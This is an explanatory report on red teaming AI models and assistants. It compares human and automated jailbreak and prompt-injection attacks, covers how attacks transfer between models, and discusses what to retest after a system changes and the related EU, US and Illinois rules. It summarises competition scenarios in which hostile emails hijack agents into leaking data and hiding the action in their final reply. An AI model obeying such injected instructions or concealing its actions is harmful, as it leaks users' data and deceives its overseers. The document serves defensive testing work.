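Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found that automation did better. They analysed records from Crucible, a free site where people practise attacking AI systems. In many of its challenges, users must get a protected chatbot to reveal a hidden string. Dreadnode, which runs the site, sells automated red teaming and later published the study of the agent that ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout.

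Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Only 1.97% of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they took on. They solved 69.5% of those where they used any automation and 47.6% of those they attempted only by hand. The site could verify each solution exactly, so errors by a judge model don't affect these figures.

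Users chose their own method, however, and those who can write an attack script may already be more skilled. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. The site did not record which method people used, so the researchers inferred it from their behaviour. One of their rules labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Someone who tried three prompts and lost interest would therefore count as a failure of manual testing. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o classified the less obvious sessions, but they disagreed, as one labelled 580 sessions automated and the other 881.

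Of the automated group's 347 pairs of a user and a challenge, 187 involved both manual and automated methods. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining the two, but these mixed efforts succeeded 63.1% of the time, against 76.9% for the 160 that used automation alone. People may have switched methods because the challenge was hard, so the data don't show whether combining them helps.

Two sessions show what each method does well. In one, a program got a chatbot to reveal a protected database entry on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. In the other, a person got a hidden string on the 12th try by disguising the request as part of a game. Successful manual efforts took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes, but the researchers warn that people don't automate challenges they can solve by hand in a few minutes.

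### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies set different tasks and counted success in different ways.

| | Nasr and colleagues | Mulla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Hijack a simulated agent, usually with a defence in place | Solve a security puzzle, often by extracting a hidden string |
| People | All contest participants, pooled | Each user separately, including beginners |
| Software | One run of a search built by researchers | Users' own scripts, often combined with manual attempts |
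| What counts as success | The agent carries out the attacker's task | The user eventually solves the challenge |
| Unit counted | One scenario | One user on one challenge |

Mulla and colleagues also report results for each challenge, which allows a rough recount using the rule behind Nasr and colleagues' pooled figure, where a challenge counts as broken once anyone has solved it. By that rule, people working only by hand broke 28 of the 30 challenges, those who used some automation broke 29, and the two groups together broke all 30. The difference between the groups is then one challenge, rather than 22 percentage points.

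Counting individuals in the other study has the opposite effect. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one beat the search and two did worse. In both studies, people as a group broke nearly everything, while many individuals did worse than software. The pooled figure from a contest is therefore a poor guide to what a company will get from hiring one or two testers.

### A competition in which the successes kept coming

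*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published in March 2026, reports on a three-week competition in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by repeatedly attacking the same models. Gray Swan, a security company, hosted it with support from AI developers and UK AISI. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also hid what it had done.

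Participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. If participants had been running out of ways to break the models, successes should have risen more slowly as attempts increased.

The steady rise shows that the models remained breakable, but not how many separate faults they had, because participants could reuse an attack that worked. In the researchers' sample of successful attacks, 63 were close variants of one template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attack success rates on some models rose after several thousand attempts, possibly when participants discovered such templates.

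The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, could easily have passed a shorter test. Attacks on it succeeded 0.5% of the time, so 100 independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Even after some 12,000 attempts, participants broke it in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These conditions favoured the attackers, who knew much more about the target than most outsiders would. The organisers also asked providers to switch off extra filters. But participants had to succeed with a single message, so the competition did not test attacks that develop over several exchanges.

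### Attacks that travel from one model to another

An expert can test only a few systems, so it matters whether an attack found on one also works on others. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against all 13 models and two more. They left out computer-use scenarios for models that can't process images.

How often an attack worked on other models depended strongly on which model it came from. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same pattern, in which attacks on robust models tend to work on less robust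 ones but not the other way round.

If an expert's attack works against a company's best-defended assistant, it is worth trying on all the company's other assistants. If attacks collected from a weak chatbot fail against a stronger assistant, that is only weak evidence that the stronger assistant is safe.

Only 44 attacks came from Opus 4.5, so each of its transfer rates is uncertain by up to about 15 percentage points either way. The experiment also changed the model while keeping the scenario the same. An attack developed on an email assistant and reused on a payroll agent would have to work with different tools, data and permissions. The template that worked in 21 scenarios suggests that some attacks can be reused this way with small edits, but the other four templates the researchers identified worked in only three to eight each.

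Gray Swan now turns the results of such contests into repeatable tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on attacks from 19 public competitions and had published reports on 78 models by early December 2026. The newest results show that prompt injection remains a problem, but much more for some models than for others. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

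### Have AI agents caught up with the experts?

Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that human attackers were often more successful than automated ones "at this moment in time". That may no longer be true for attacks with a clearly defined goal. OpenAI has trained an attacker model called GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. *GPT-Red* (2026) took scenarios from the Gray Swan competition and replaced the human-written attacks with ones written by the model. GPT-Red had the highest average success rate of the methods compared and did substantially better than the human red teamers.

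According to a footnote in the paper, this does not make GPT-Red universally better than people. The competition's organisers had already chosen the user's task, the place where an attacker could insert text and the harmful action, so the comparison covers writing the attack but not the scoping that comes before it. GPT-Red also attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios that its developers had held back from training. It made about the same progress as an ordinary GPT-5.5 model on the easy tasks and did better on the hard ones, but this experiment did not include human attackers.

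Anthropic has made a similar claim about its own automated system. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (October 2026), the system beat human participants in 23 of 24 safety tests and found vulnerabilities in safety classifiers within 48 hours. The result let Anthropic bring forward a goal it had set for January 2027. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and the number of wins is hard to interpret without knowing the margins and how much time the people had.

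Government testers have also automated attacks that once took expert effort. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. People had to invent the technique, but software can apply it repeatedly.

These results make it hard to argue that organisations need people because software writes weaker attacks. The stronger remaining argument concerns the work around the attack, such as planning and evaluation. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared the instructions that organisations give to human and AI red teamers. People can turn a description of the context into a strategy and move between attacking and evaluating. Agents need much more detailed instructions about methods, though they can work through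 any interface. This evidence comes largely from how people have instructed agents so far, so it may reflect habit as much as what agents can do.

Some tools split a single conversation between automation and an expert. *Beyond manual red teaming*, by the AI company Faculty, describes ARES, a tool that generates many conversations automatically and lets an expert take over any of them at any point. Faculty compared testing with and without ARES, using seven biology experts from the research organisation SecureBio, but advises caution with the numbers because the group was so small.

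### How many expert hours one system takes

The time needed to break a model varies widely, even between subjects on the same model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of UK AISI's red team says testers needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The developer had concentrated its defences on a narrow set of requests.

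Developers have also made this work slower. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time rose from minutes to several hours. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In May 2026, its red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). For another system, the team used a custom program to send thousands of prompts, so an hour of expert work can include a lot of automation.

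An expert could attack 200 systems in about 33 hours at ten minutes each, but would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, at five hours each. Both figures cover one kind of harm on one version of each system, and neither includes learning what the systems do, setting up test accounts, or writing reports. The times also come from highly skilled specialists attacking models, and an application with connectors and tools has more parts to examine.

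### What experts cost, and why their results are hard to repeat

Prize money per successful attack understates the cost of finding distinct failures through a public competition. Gray Swan's $40,000 prize pool works out at about $4.60 per successful attack, less than the $12.50 per failure that Wei and colleagues estimated for their automated search. But many of the successful attacks were variants of one another, and the prize money leaves out the organisers' work and the time of participants who won nothing. In an earlier Gray Swan contest with a $171,800 prize pool, 161 people out of thousands won prizes. Most companies also could not invite hundreds of strangers to attack an assistant that reads internal mail without revealing how the assistant works, even if the messages were invented.

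Hiring a small team avoids that problem, but the results then depend on who is on the team. In the competition with the $40,000 prize pool, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate share of the successes, and four of the five widely reusable templates each came from one person. A company that hired ten participants at random could easily have missed all four. Experts also tire, and testing for disturbing content can harm them. Microsoft's team lets testers step away from such work and provides mental health support.

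Expert tests are hard to repeat because the testers learn from the first one. If they break the June version of an assistant faster than the March version, the assistant may have become weaker, or the testers may have become better at attacking it. A different team would bring different skills and ideas, so its results would also be hard to compare with the first team's.

Nasr and colleagues' contest shows that the resulting rates can be misleading. Participants attacked six models with and without PromptGuard, a filter meant to detect attacks. On five of the six, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter on. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter probably didn't make the models that much easier to hijack. More likely, the two challenges attracted different people, or participants reused attacks they had already developed.

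Even an exact copy of an attack may not work twice. When the Gray Swan researchers reran successful attacks on the same models they had broken, many failed, and the researchers recommend running each attack several times. An expert's report is therefore most useful to later testers if it includes the exact attack, the system's configuration, and how many times the expert tried the attack and how many times it succeeded.

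## After a change, what should be tested again?

When a developer changes the email assistant after an expert has tested it, someone has to decide which tests to repeat and whether the expert needs to come back. Repeating everything is safest but takes the most work. If an organisation had 200 systems, each with 600 automated tests and 12 versions a year, running every test just once on each version would take 1.44 million runs a year. Engineers face the same problem with ordinary software, and they often rerun only the tests that a change could affect.

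### Recording what each result depends on

To select tests this way, a team first needs an inventory of each system's parts. For the email assistant, it lists the model version, system prompt, tools and their descriptions, connectors, sources of retrieved data, filter settings and permissions. For text such as the prompt, a program can store a fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the text. Editing even one character changes the code, so comparing today's fingerprints with yesterday's reveals an edit even if the developer didn't record it.

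The team also records which parts each test depends on. A suite of 600 tests for the assistant might look like this:

| Tests | Number | Parts they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails that try to make the assistant send out data | 200 | Model, prompt, retrieved data, filters, send tool |
| Jailbreaks typed by an employee | 150 | Model, prompt, filters |
| Requests for advice that could do harm | 100 | Model, prompt |
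| Attempts to open mailboxes that are off limits | 100 | Connector, permissions |
| Checks that a message reaches only its named recipients | 50 | Send tool |

The last two groups don't involve the model. For example, a tester can check directly on the mail server whether the assistant's account has permission to open a given mailbox.

If D(t) is the set of parts that test t depends on, and C is the set of parts that have changed, the tests to rerun are

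R = { t : D(t) ∩ C ≠ ∅ }

or every test that depends on at least one changed part. In ordinary software, this rule can rule out most of a suite because each test uses only a little of the code. It is much less selective here, since 450 of the 600 tests depend on both the model and the prompt.

Suppose the assistant's 12 versions in a year consist of two new models, six prompt edits and four changes to the send tool's code. The team runs 450 tests for each new model and for the two prompt edits that alter instructions about tools. The other four edits affect only formatting, so the team runs one test in ten, or 45. Each tool change calls for 250 tests. The total is

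2 × 450 + 2 × 450 + 4 × 45 + 4 × 250 = 2,980 runs

compared with 7,200 for repeating everything. Selection saves nearly 60%, but 200 such systems would still need about 600,000 runs a year.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, frozen set of tests that covers the most important tasks and past failures. The set runs automatically after a change to the model, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents, and after a major update to the documents themselves. Testers then look for weaker refusals or new leaks instead of expecting identical text. These triggers don't include changes to tools or permissions, so a team testing an agent would have to add them.

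### Three changes to the email assistant

When a developer rewords the system prompt, the team compares the old and new text. If only the layout of summaries has changed, the team runs a sample of the 450 tests, and runs the rest only if it finds something unexpected. If the developer has deleted the instruction to ask before sending, the team runs all 200 hostile emails and checks for messages sent without confirmation. It can skip the mailbox tests, because no wording in the prompt can give the assistant's account access to another mailbox.

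When a model is updated, the team runs all 450 tests on the new version, and ideally on the old one too, so that it can compare the results attack by attack. These tests cover only known attacks, so the team should also run an adaptive search against the new version. If 150 systems share the model, an expert could examine one or two of the systems that could do the most harm, and the team could try any successful attacks on the others.

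The third change is a tool that can send payments. Its description becomes part of what the model reads, so the team reruns the 450 tests. The assistant might pass them all, but none involves a payment. The team therefore needs new tests, and test selection can only find existing ones that a change might affect. An expert has to work out who could cause a wrong payment, for example an outsider who sends a false change of bank details, or the assistant itself if it confuses two suppliers. The expert also has to check whether the payment system requires a second person's approval, and whether the assistant could get around it.

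To decide which changes call for an expert, teams can use questions from draft EU guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the draft asks whether a software update gives attackers a new way in, makes a new kind of attack possible, or changes how likely or how harmful a known risk is. The payment tool does all of these, while a change to the layout of summaries probably does none. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and its paper had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

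The same paper explains why an inventory should also list the systems that use each system's output. In its hypothetical hospital, one AI system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. A second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The first system's supplier recalibrates it on data from more recent patients, which makes its estimates more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system may now perform worse, because "high risk" no longer means what it did when the hospital tested the alarms. Nobody has changed the alarm system, so a team that checks only for changes to each system's own parts would not retest it.

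### Choosing which tests to run first

When a change affects 450 tests and there is time to run only 150, testers need to know which ones are most likely to reveal a problem. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for ranking them. The researchers tried it on mini-swe-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs, with 500 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

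The method starts by sorting the tests into groups. Within each group, the old version behaved similarly and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. After a change, testers run K tests from each group s on the new version and calculate the change in the failure rate:

ΔFR(s) = FR_new(s) − FR_old(s)

A classifier uses this difference, along with the share of the group's tests that the K tests make up, to predict whether the group has got worse. The share matters because a rise measured on two of a group's twenty tests is weaker evidence than the same rise measured on ten. Testers then run the remaining tests in the groups that seem to have got worse, starting with those where the program's behaviour has changed most.

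To find out which groups had really got worse, the researchers compared results on all 500 tasks before and after four changes. They took some of these results from a public leaderboard and ran the rest themselves:

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from a different family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
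| First prompt edit | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt edit | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the changes improved the overall result, but each made results worse for some groups. The agent solved 29 fewer tasks after the first prompt edit, which renamed the command for submitting finished work and clarified when to use it. The edit looked minor, so someone reading it would probably not have marked it for a full retest.

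Some of the declines may be due to chance. The groups contained about ten tasks on average, and Muse and colleagues counted any rise in failures as a decline, so one extra failed task was enough. They set the model's temperature to zero, which reduces random variation but doesn't eliminate it. *ReCatcher* (2025) found a similar pattern in older models. GPT-4o was worse than its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, at handling missing imports (imports are the lines that load code from a library).

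The ranking method found the declining groups sooner than a random order did, but the researchers had no stronger method to compare it with. Nobody has shown that it works for attacks. Attacks are also harder to rank this way because almost all of them fail against a well-defended assistant before the update. If the update lets one attack in a group of ten succeed, a sample of two will miss it 80% of the time. A team could use this kind of ranking to decide what to run first, but should still run every test for the most severe harms.

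### Turning an expert's finding into a regression test

Suppose an expert finds that a hostile email posing as a notice from the IT department can make the assistant forward a confidential figure. Before anyone fixes the problem, the team repeats the attack on a copy of the assistant with the same configuration. If it succeeds in 6 of 20 tries, the estimated success rate is 30%. A single failed try after the fix would be weak evidence that the fix works, since the attack failed 70% of the time before it. If the fix did nothing, all n independent tries would fail with probability 0.7ⁿ, which falls below 5% at nine tries. Six successes in 20 are also compatible with a true rate as low as 12%, and at that rate the team would need 24 tries to bring the probability below 5%.

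Next, the team removes features of the email one at a time to see which matter. The IT department may be irrelevant, and the attack may depend on the message appearing to describe a routine procedure. The team can then write variants that keep that feature but change the sender, the wording, the language or the place where the text appears. It should hide some of the variants from the developers who are fixing the problem. If the fix stops only the variants the developers have seen, they have blocked particular phrases without fixing the weakness.

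The test also needs a definition of success that works however the assistant words its reply. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) explains that testers can't simply compare a language model's output with one expected text, because many different replies may be correct. It suggests checking for consistent behaviour instead. In its example, a model given 100 differently worded requests for the same piece of code should produce working code at least 95% of the time. For the email assistant, the team can check whether a planted figure reached the test mail server. A 95% pass mark would be far too low for leaks, because an attacker who fails can send another email.

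Each attack should have a legitimate counterpart, such as a real request from the IT department that the assistant should carry out. Otherwise a developer could pass the test by stopping the assistant from forwarding anything.

The team then searches the inventory for other systems that may share the weakness, meaning every system that reads text from outsiders and can also send something out. If 60 of the 200 systems meet both conditions, running 20 variants nine times on each takes 10,800 runs. Someone has to adapt the tests first, which may take longer than running them. Success on a payroll agent, for example, might mean a changed bank account instead of a forwarded figure.

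A suite built this way loses much of the value of the expert's test, because the expert adapted to the assistant's replies and the stored variants stay the same. An assistant that passes now resists one family of attacks in these forms, but it may still have the underlying weakness of obeying instructions from strangers. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues broke two defences that had held up well against fixed attacks, so it is worth giving the expert a few hours to attack the fix itself.

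Old tests also become less informative as developers repeatedly use them to check their work, and the suite keeps growing. A red team that tests 26 products a year, as Microsoft's did, and turns one finding from each into 20 variants will add 520 tests a year. If an attack variant has failed on every system for a year, the team can run it less often, but should keep it because a later change may bring the weakness back.

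### Version pinning, release gates and staged release

Version pinning means asking a supplier for a fixed, dated version of a model or tool instead of whatever it currently offers under that name. This lets an organisation choose when to upgrade. If 150 systems share a model, the organisation can move ten of them first and fix any problems before moving the rest. It can also run the old and new versions side by side, which makes a small decline easier to detect.

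Pinning has drawbacks. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so an organisation that has postponed several upgrades may have to make them all at once. Until it upgrades, it also misses improvements, including better resistance to attack. Pinning one part also doesn't stop the others from changing. A pinned model can still receive a new prompt, and a pinned tool can return different results because of a change on a server.

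A release gate for the email assistant might block an update after a confirmed leak or wrong payment. A rise in the average attack success rate would only trigger a retest, since it could be a false alarm. A gate based only on the overall result would have let through three of the four changes in the experiment by Muse and colleagues, including the one that made a quarter of the groups worse.

A gate works only if every change has to go through it. The person who altered Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed xAI's review process. Experts also need a way to stop a release over a concern that no test measures, such as the one some of OpenAI's testers had about the GPT-4o update. But a slow gate can delay an urgent fix. To limit the delay, a team could run the tests for severe harms first, release the fix, and then complete the other tests.

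In a staged release, an organisation gives a new version to a few users and watches for problems before extending it to everyone. Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 employees use the new assistant for ten tasks a day each. They complete 25,000 tasks in five working days. If ordinary use causes a certain failure once in 10,000 tasks, the company should expect about 2.5 cases that week, with a probability of at least one of

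1 − e^(−2.5) ≈ 92%

This works for finding accidents but provides poor evidence about attacks. If no criminal emails those 500 people during the week, the company learns nothing about how the assistant handles a hostile email.

An organisation can also widen the assistant's permissions in stages. The assistant could at first only draft payments, then send small ones with a person's approval, and later do more. Similarly, when an urgent business need leads a bank to use a statistical model before validating it, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

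### Changes that a supplier makes

All of this assumes that the organisation knows about the change. Suppliers may alter a model or tool without telling their customers, who may not be able to inspect it. The Federal Reserve's guidance notes that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods, and recommends that banks monitor how a vendor's model performs in use.

A contract can require a supplier to announce changes in advance. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply components for a system it classes as high-risk to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access needed to comply with the Act. But CERRE finds that the Act barely covers how companies should notify one another of modifications. Someone who modifies another company's system apparently has no direct duty to tell the original provider.

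If a supplier doesn't announce changes, the organisation has to look for them itself. It can monitor the log probabilities of a model's replies, as Chauvin and colleagues did, or run a few fixed tests every day. It also needs to rerun the main suite on a schedule. If it does this every 30 days and the supplier makes a silent change on a random day, the change will go untested for 15 days on average and 30 at most. Scheduled tests with up-to-date attacks also help with systems that nobody has changed, since attackers keep learning.

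Testing on a schedule also catches small changes that add up. Ten prompt edits might each seem too minor for a full retest but together give the assistant much more freedom to act. CERRE suggests that EU regulators could require a periodic check of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial one, though it notes that this would add to companies' compliance work.

### What the rules require after a change

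Some rules apply when a system changes and others at fixed intervals. They also apply to different organisations, and two of the best-known US documents bind nobody:

| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | After a change | On a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, including anyone who becomes one by modifying a system | New conformity assessment if the modification is substantial | Ongoing monitoring |
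| FDA change control plans | Makers of medical devices that have an authorised plan | The tests in the plan | Depends on the plan |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Nobody | Validation that takes account of how often and how much a model changes | No fixed interval |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | Change management as part of monitoring | Regular testing at an interval the organisation chooses |
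| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model | Annual audit for large developers |

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must carry out a conformity assessment before selling or using it. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For most of the uses the Act lists, providers carry out the assessment without an outside body.

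CERRE explains that Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its intended purpose. Another company that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The new assessment can build on earlier work, and the Commission's guide to EU product rules states that companies need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

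These duties have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Systems already on the market by then come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

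The legal test can give a very different answer from a security team's. Paying suppliers is not a listed high-risk use, so giving the email assistant a payment tool would not require a conformity assessment, even though it is the most dangerous of the three changes. A company that built a tool on the same model to rank job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it left the model unchanged. If recruiters used the general assistant only to summarise CVs, CERRE considers the legal position unclear.

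It is also unclear whether a supplier's model upgrade counts as a substantial modification. CERRE describes a vendor that replaces the model inside a recruitment system with a newer one, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. The answer depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated such upgrades, so providers have a reason to define that assessment broadly. A staged release also raises a legal question, since giving some users an updated high-risk system could count as deploying a modified one. *Article 96*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and CERRE reported in June 2026 that they were still in development.

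Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed medical device manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how each will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a model on new scans and set the accuracy it must reach before release.

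As with the email assistant's inventory, someone decides before a change which tests it will need. This suits changes that a manufacturer can predict, but a plan can't specify the right test for an attack that nobody has invented. The AI Act has a narrower version for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined and documented them in the first assessment.

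The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new guidance says that when and how often banks validate a model should depend partly on how often and how extensively it changes. It also describes keeping a model inventory as common practice. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

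The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It may therefore cover a bank's credit-scoring model but not its email assistant. Banks must rely on their own risk management for generative and agentic systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a companion bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about how banks use these systems. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from a consultancy, still described that request as planned.

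The 2023 version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It recommends testing AI systems before deployment and regularly while they operate, keeping an inventory of them, and including change management in plans for monitoring them. It doesn't specify how often to test, so an organisation could follow it with either monthly or yearly tests.

**Illinois.** The state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) sets some duties that apply when a model changes and others that recur every year. Under the bill that the legislature passed, as summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models). Large developers must also update their safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The audit duty applies to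 developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The governor signed the Act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit requirement starts a year later. Similar laws in California and New York do not require an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

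The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the Act. A developer could release several models between audits, although each would need its own transparency report. The Act does not require an audit of a company that builds its email assistant on one of these models, and the developer's audit would not cover that company's prompt, connectors or payment tool.

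## How should limited testing be divided among many systems?

A team that knows which tests to repeat after a change still has to decide which systems its experts should test. Suppose an organisation has 200 AI systems and can pay for 24 expert engagements a year, each lasting ten working days. If the experts tested every system in turn, more than eight years would pass between engagements on the same system. Automated tests can run on every system daily, but they find fewer of the failures that take skill to find. The best way to divide the testing depends partly on how quickly each system's results go out of date, which a simple model can illustrate.

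### How long a result stays current

Suppose material changes to a system arrive at random, at an average rate of r a month, and each one makes the last test result out of date until the next test. The chance that a result is still current t months after the test is then e^(−rt). If tests come every T months, the average of this chance over the whole interval is

currency = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

The formula comes from *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, by Cho and Garcia-Molina, who applied it to a search engine's stored copies of web pages.

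If systems are tested once a year (T = 12 months), the result for a system that changes twice a month (rT = 24) is current about 4% of the time, or roughly two weeks a year. The result for a system that changes once in 20 months (rT = 0.6) is current 75% of the time.

### A deep test every year or a shallow one every day

Suppose also that an expert finds 80% of a system's failures and an automated test finds 30%. These rates are only illustrative. Multiplying each by the currency of the result gives the share of a system's present failures that an up-to-date test has revealed, averaged over the year:

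| System | Yearly expert test | Daily automated test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two changes a month | 3% | 29% | 31% |
| One change in 20 months | 60% | 30% | 68% |

The last column assumes that the expert finds everything the automated test finds, plus another 50% of the failures. To match the daily test, an expert would have to return to the fast-changing system about every five and a half weeks, which would use nine of the 24 engagements.

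The two kinds of test do equally well when

0.8 × (1 − e^(−12r)) / (12r) ≈ 0.3

because a daily result is almost always current. The solution is r ≈ 0.2, or one change in five months. Below that rate the yearly expert test reveals more, and above it the daily automated test does. The crossover moves if the detection rates change. If automation found only 10% of failures, it would come at one change every six weeks, and if automation found 50%, at about one change a year. Attacker models have been getting better, which favours automation on more and more systems.

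Most organisations can afford to run automated tests anyway, so it is more useful to ask how much an expert would add. The expert adds about 2 percentage points on the fast-changing system and 38 on the slow-changing one.

### What the model leaves out

A change rarely makes every result out of date. If each change affected only one result in ten, the system with two changes a month would behave as if it had one every five months. That is the crossover rate, at which the two kinds of test would do about equally well. A team that records what each result depends on can therefore treat some fast-changing systems as if they changed less often. However, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends more retesting when the stakes are high or the change is hard to inspect.

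Results can also go out of date between logged changes. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied a voice-and-video agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. Engineers logged three releases that affected the agent's behaviour, but its reliability also shifted between them. After about five weeks, the uncertainty from these shifts was as large as the biggest difference observed around any release.

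The five-week figure is imprecise because it is based on only a few sudden shifts. The reviewers also scored qualities such as interruptions and delays, and resistance to attack may last for more or less time. But the figure is one of the few estimates of this kind from a system in real use, and it suggests that a yearly test can be out of date for most of the year even when releases are months apart.

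The assumption that changes arrive at random fits web pages well. Cho and Garcia-Molina checked it on about 720,000 pages that they fetched daily for four months in 1999. But software teams often make changes in bursts. If all 24 of a system's yearly changes came in one week in June, the results of an expert's test in July would stay current until the following June.

In the model, an expert's work also loses all its value once the system changes. In practice, developers will have fixed some of the failures, and testers can turn others into regression tests, as *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) recommends. If an expert's findings raised the automated detection rate from 30% to 40%, the fast-changing system would gain almost 10 percentage points for as long as those tests stayed useful, nearly five times what the expert's own results add.

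Failures also differ in severity. Suppose a system has ten failures, nine that would cost $1,000 each and one that would cost $100,000. If the daily automated test finds 30% of the small ones but can't find the large one, it finds $2,700 of the $109,000 total, or about 2.5%. The yearly expert test, which has an 80% chance of finding each failure, then does slightly better than the daily test even on the system that changes twice a month.

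Repeating an automated test won't reveal a large failure if the test never tries the right kind of attack. For example, a test that covers only one application will always miss a failure that requires that application to interact with another.

Some failures that an automated test could trigger are too rare for it to find. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the most that one result can change a belief about safety under a fixed testing budget. For example, a system that never produces a certain harm is about 20 times as likely to get a clean result in 300 attempts as a system that produces it in 1% of attempts. If the second system produces the harm only once in 100,000 attempts, the ratio is 1.003, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the harm is absent.

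Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security vendor APIsec, compared eight evaluation suites with this limit. The suites were large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that bugs often go undetected, particularly if the red team has limited access or resources.

### How often to revisit what changes fastest

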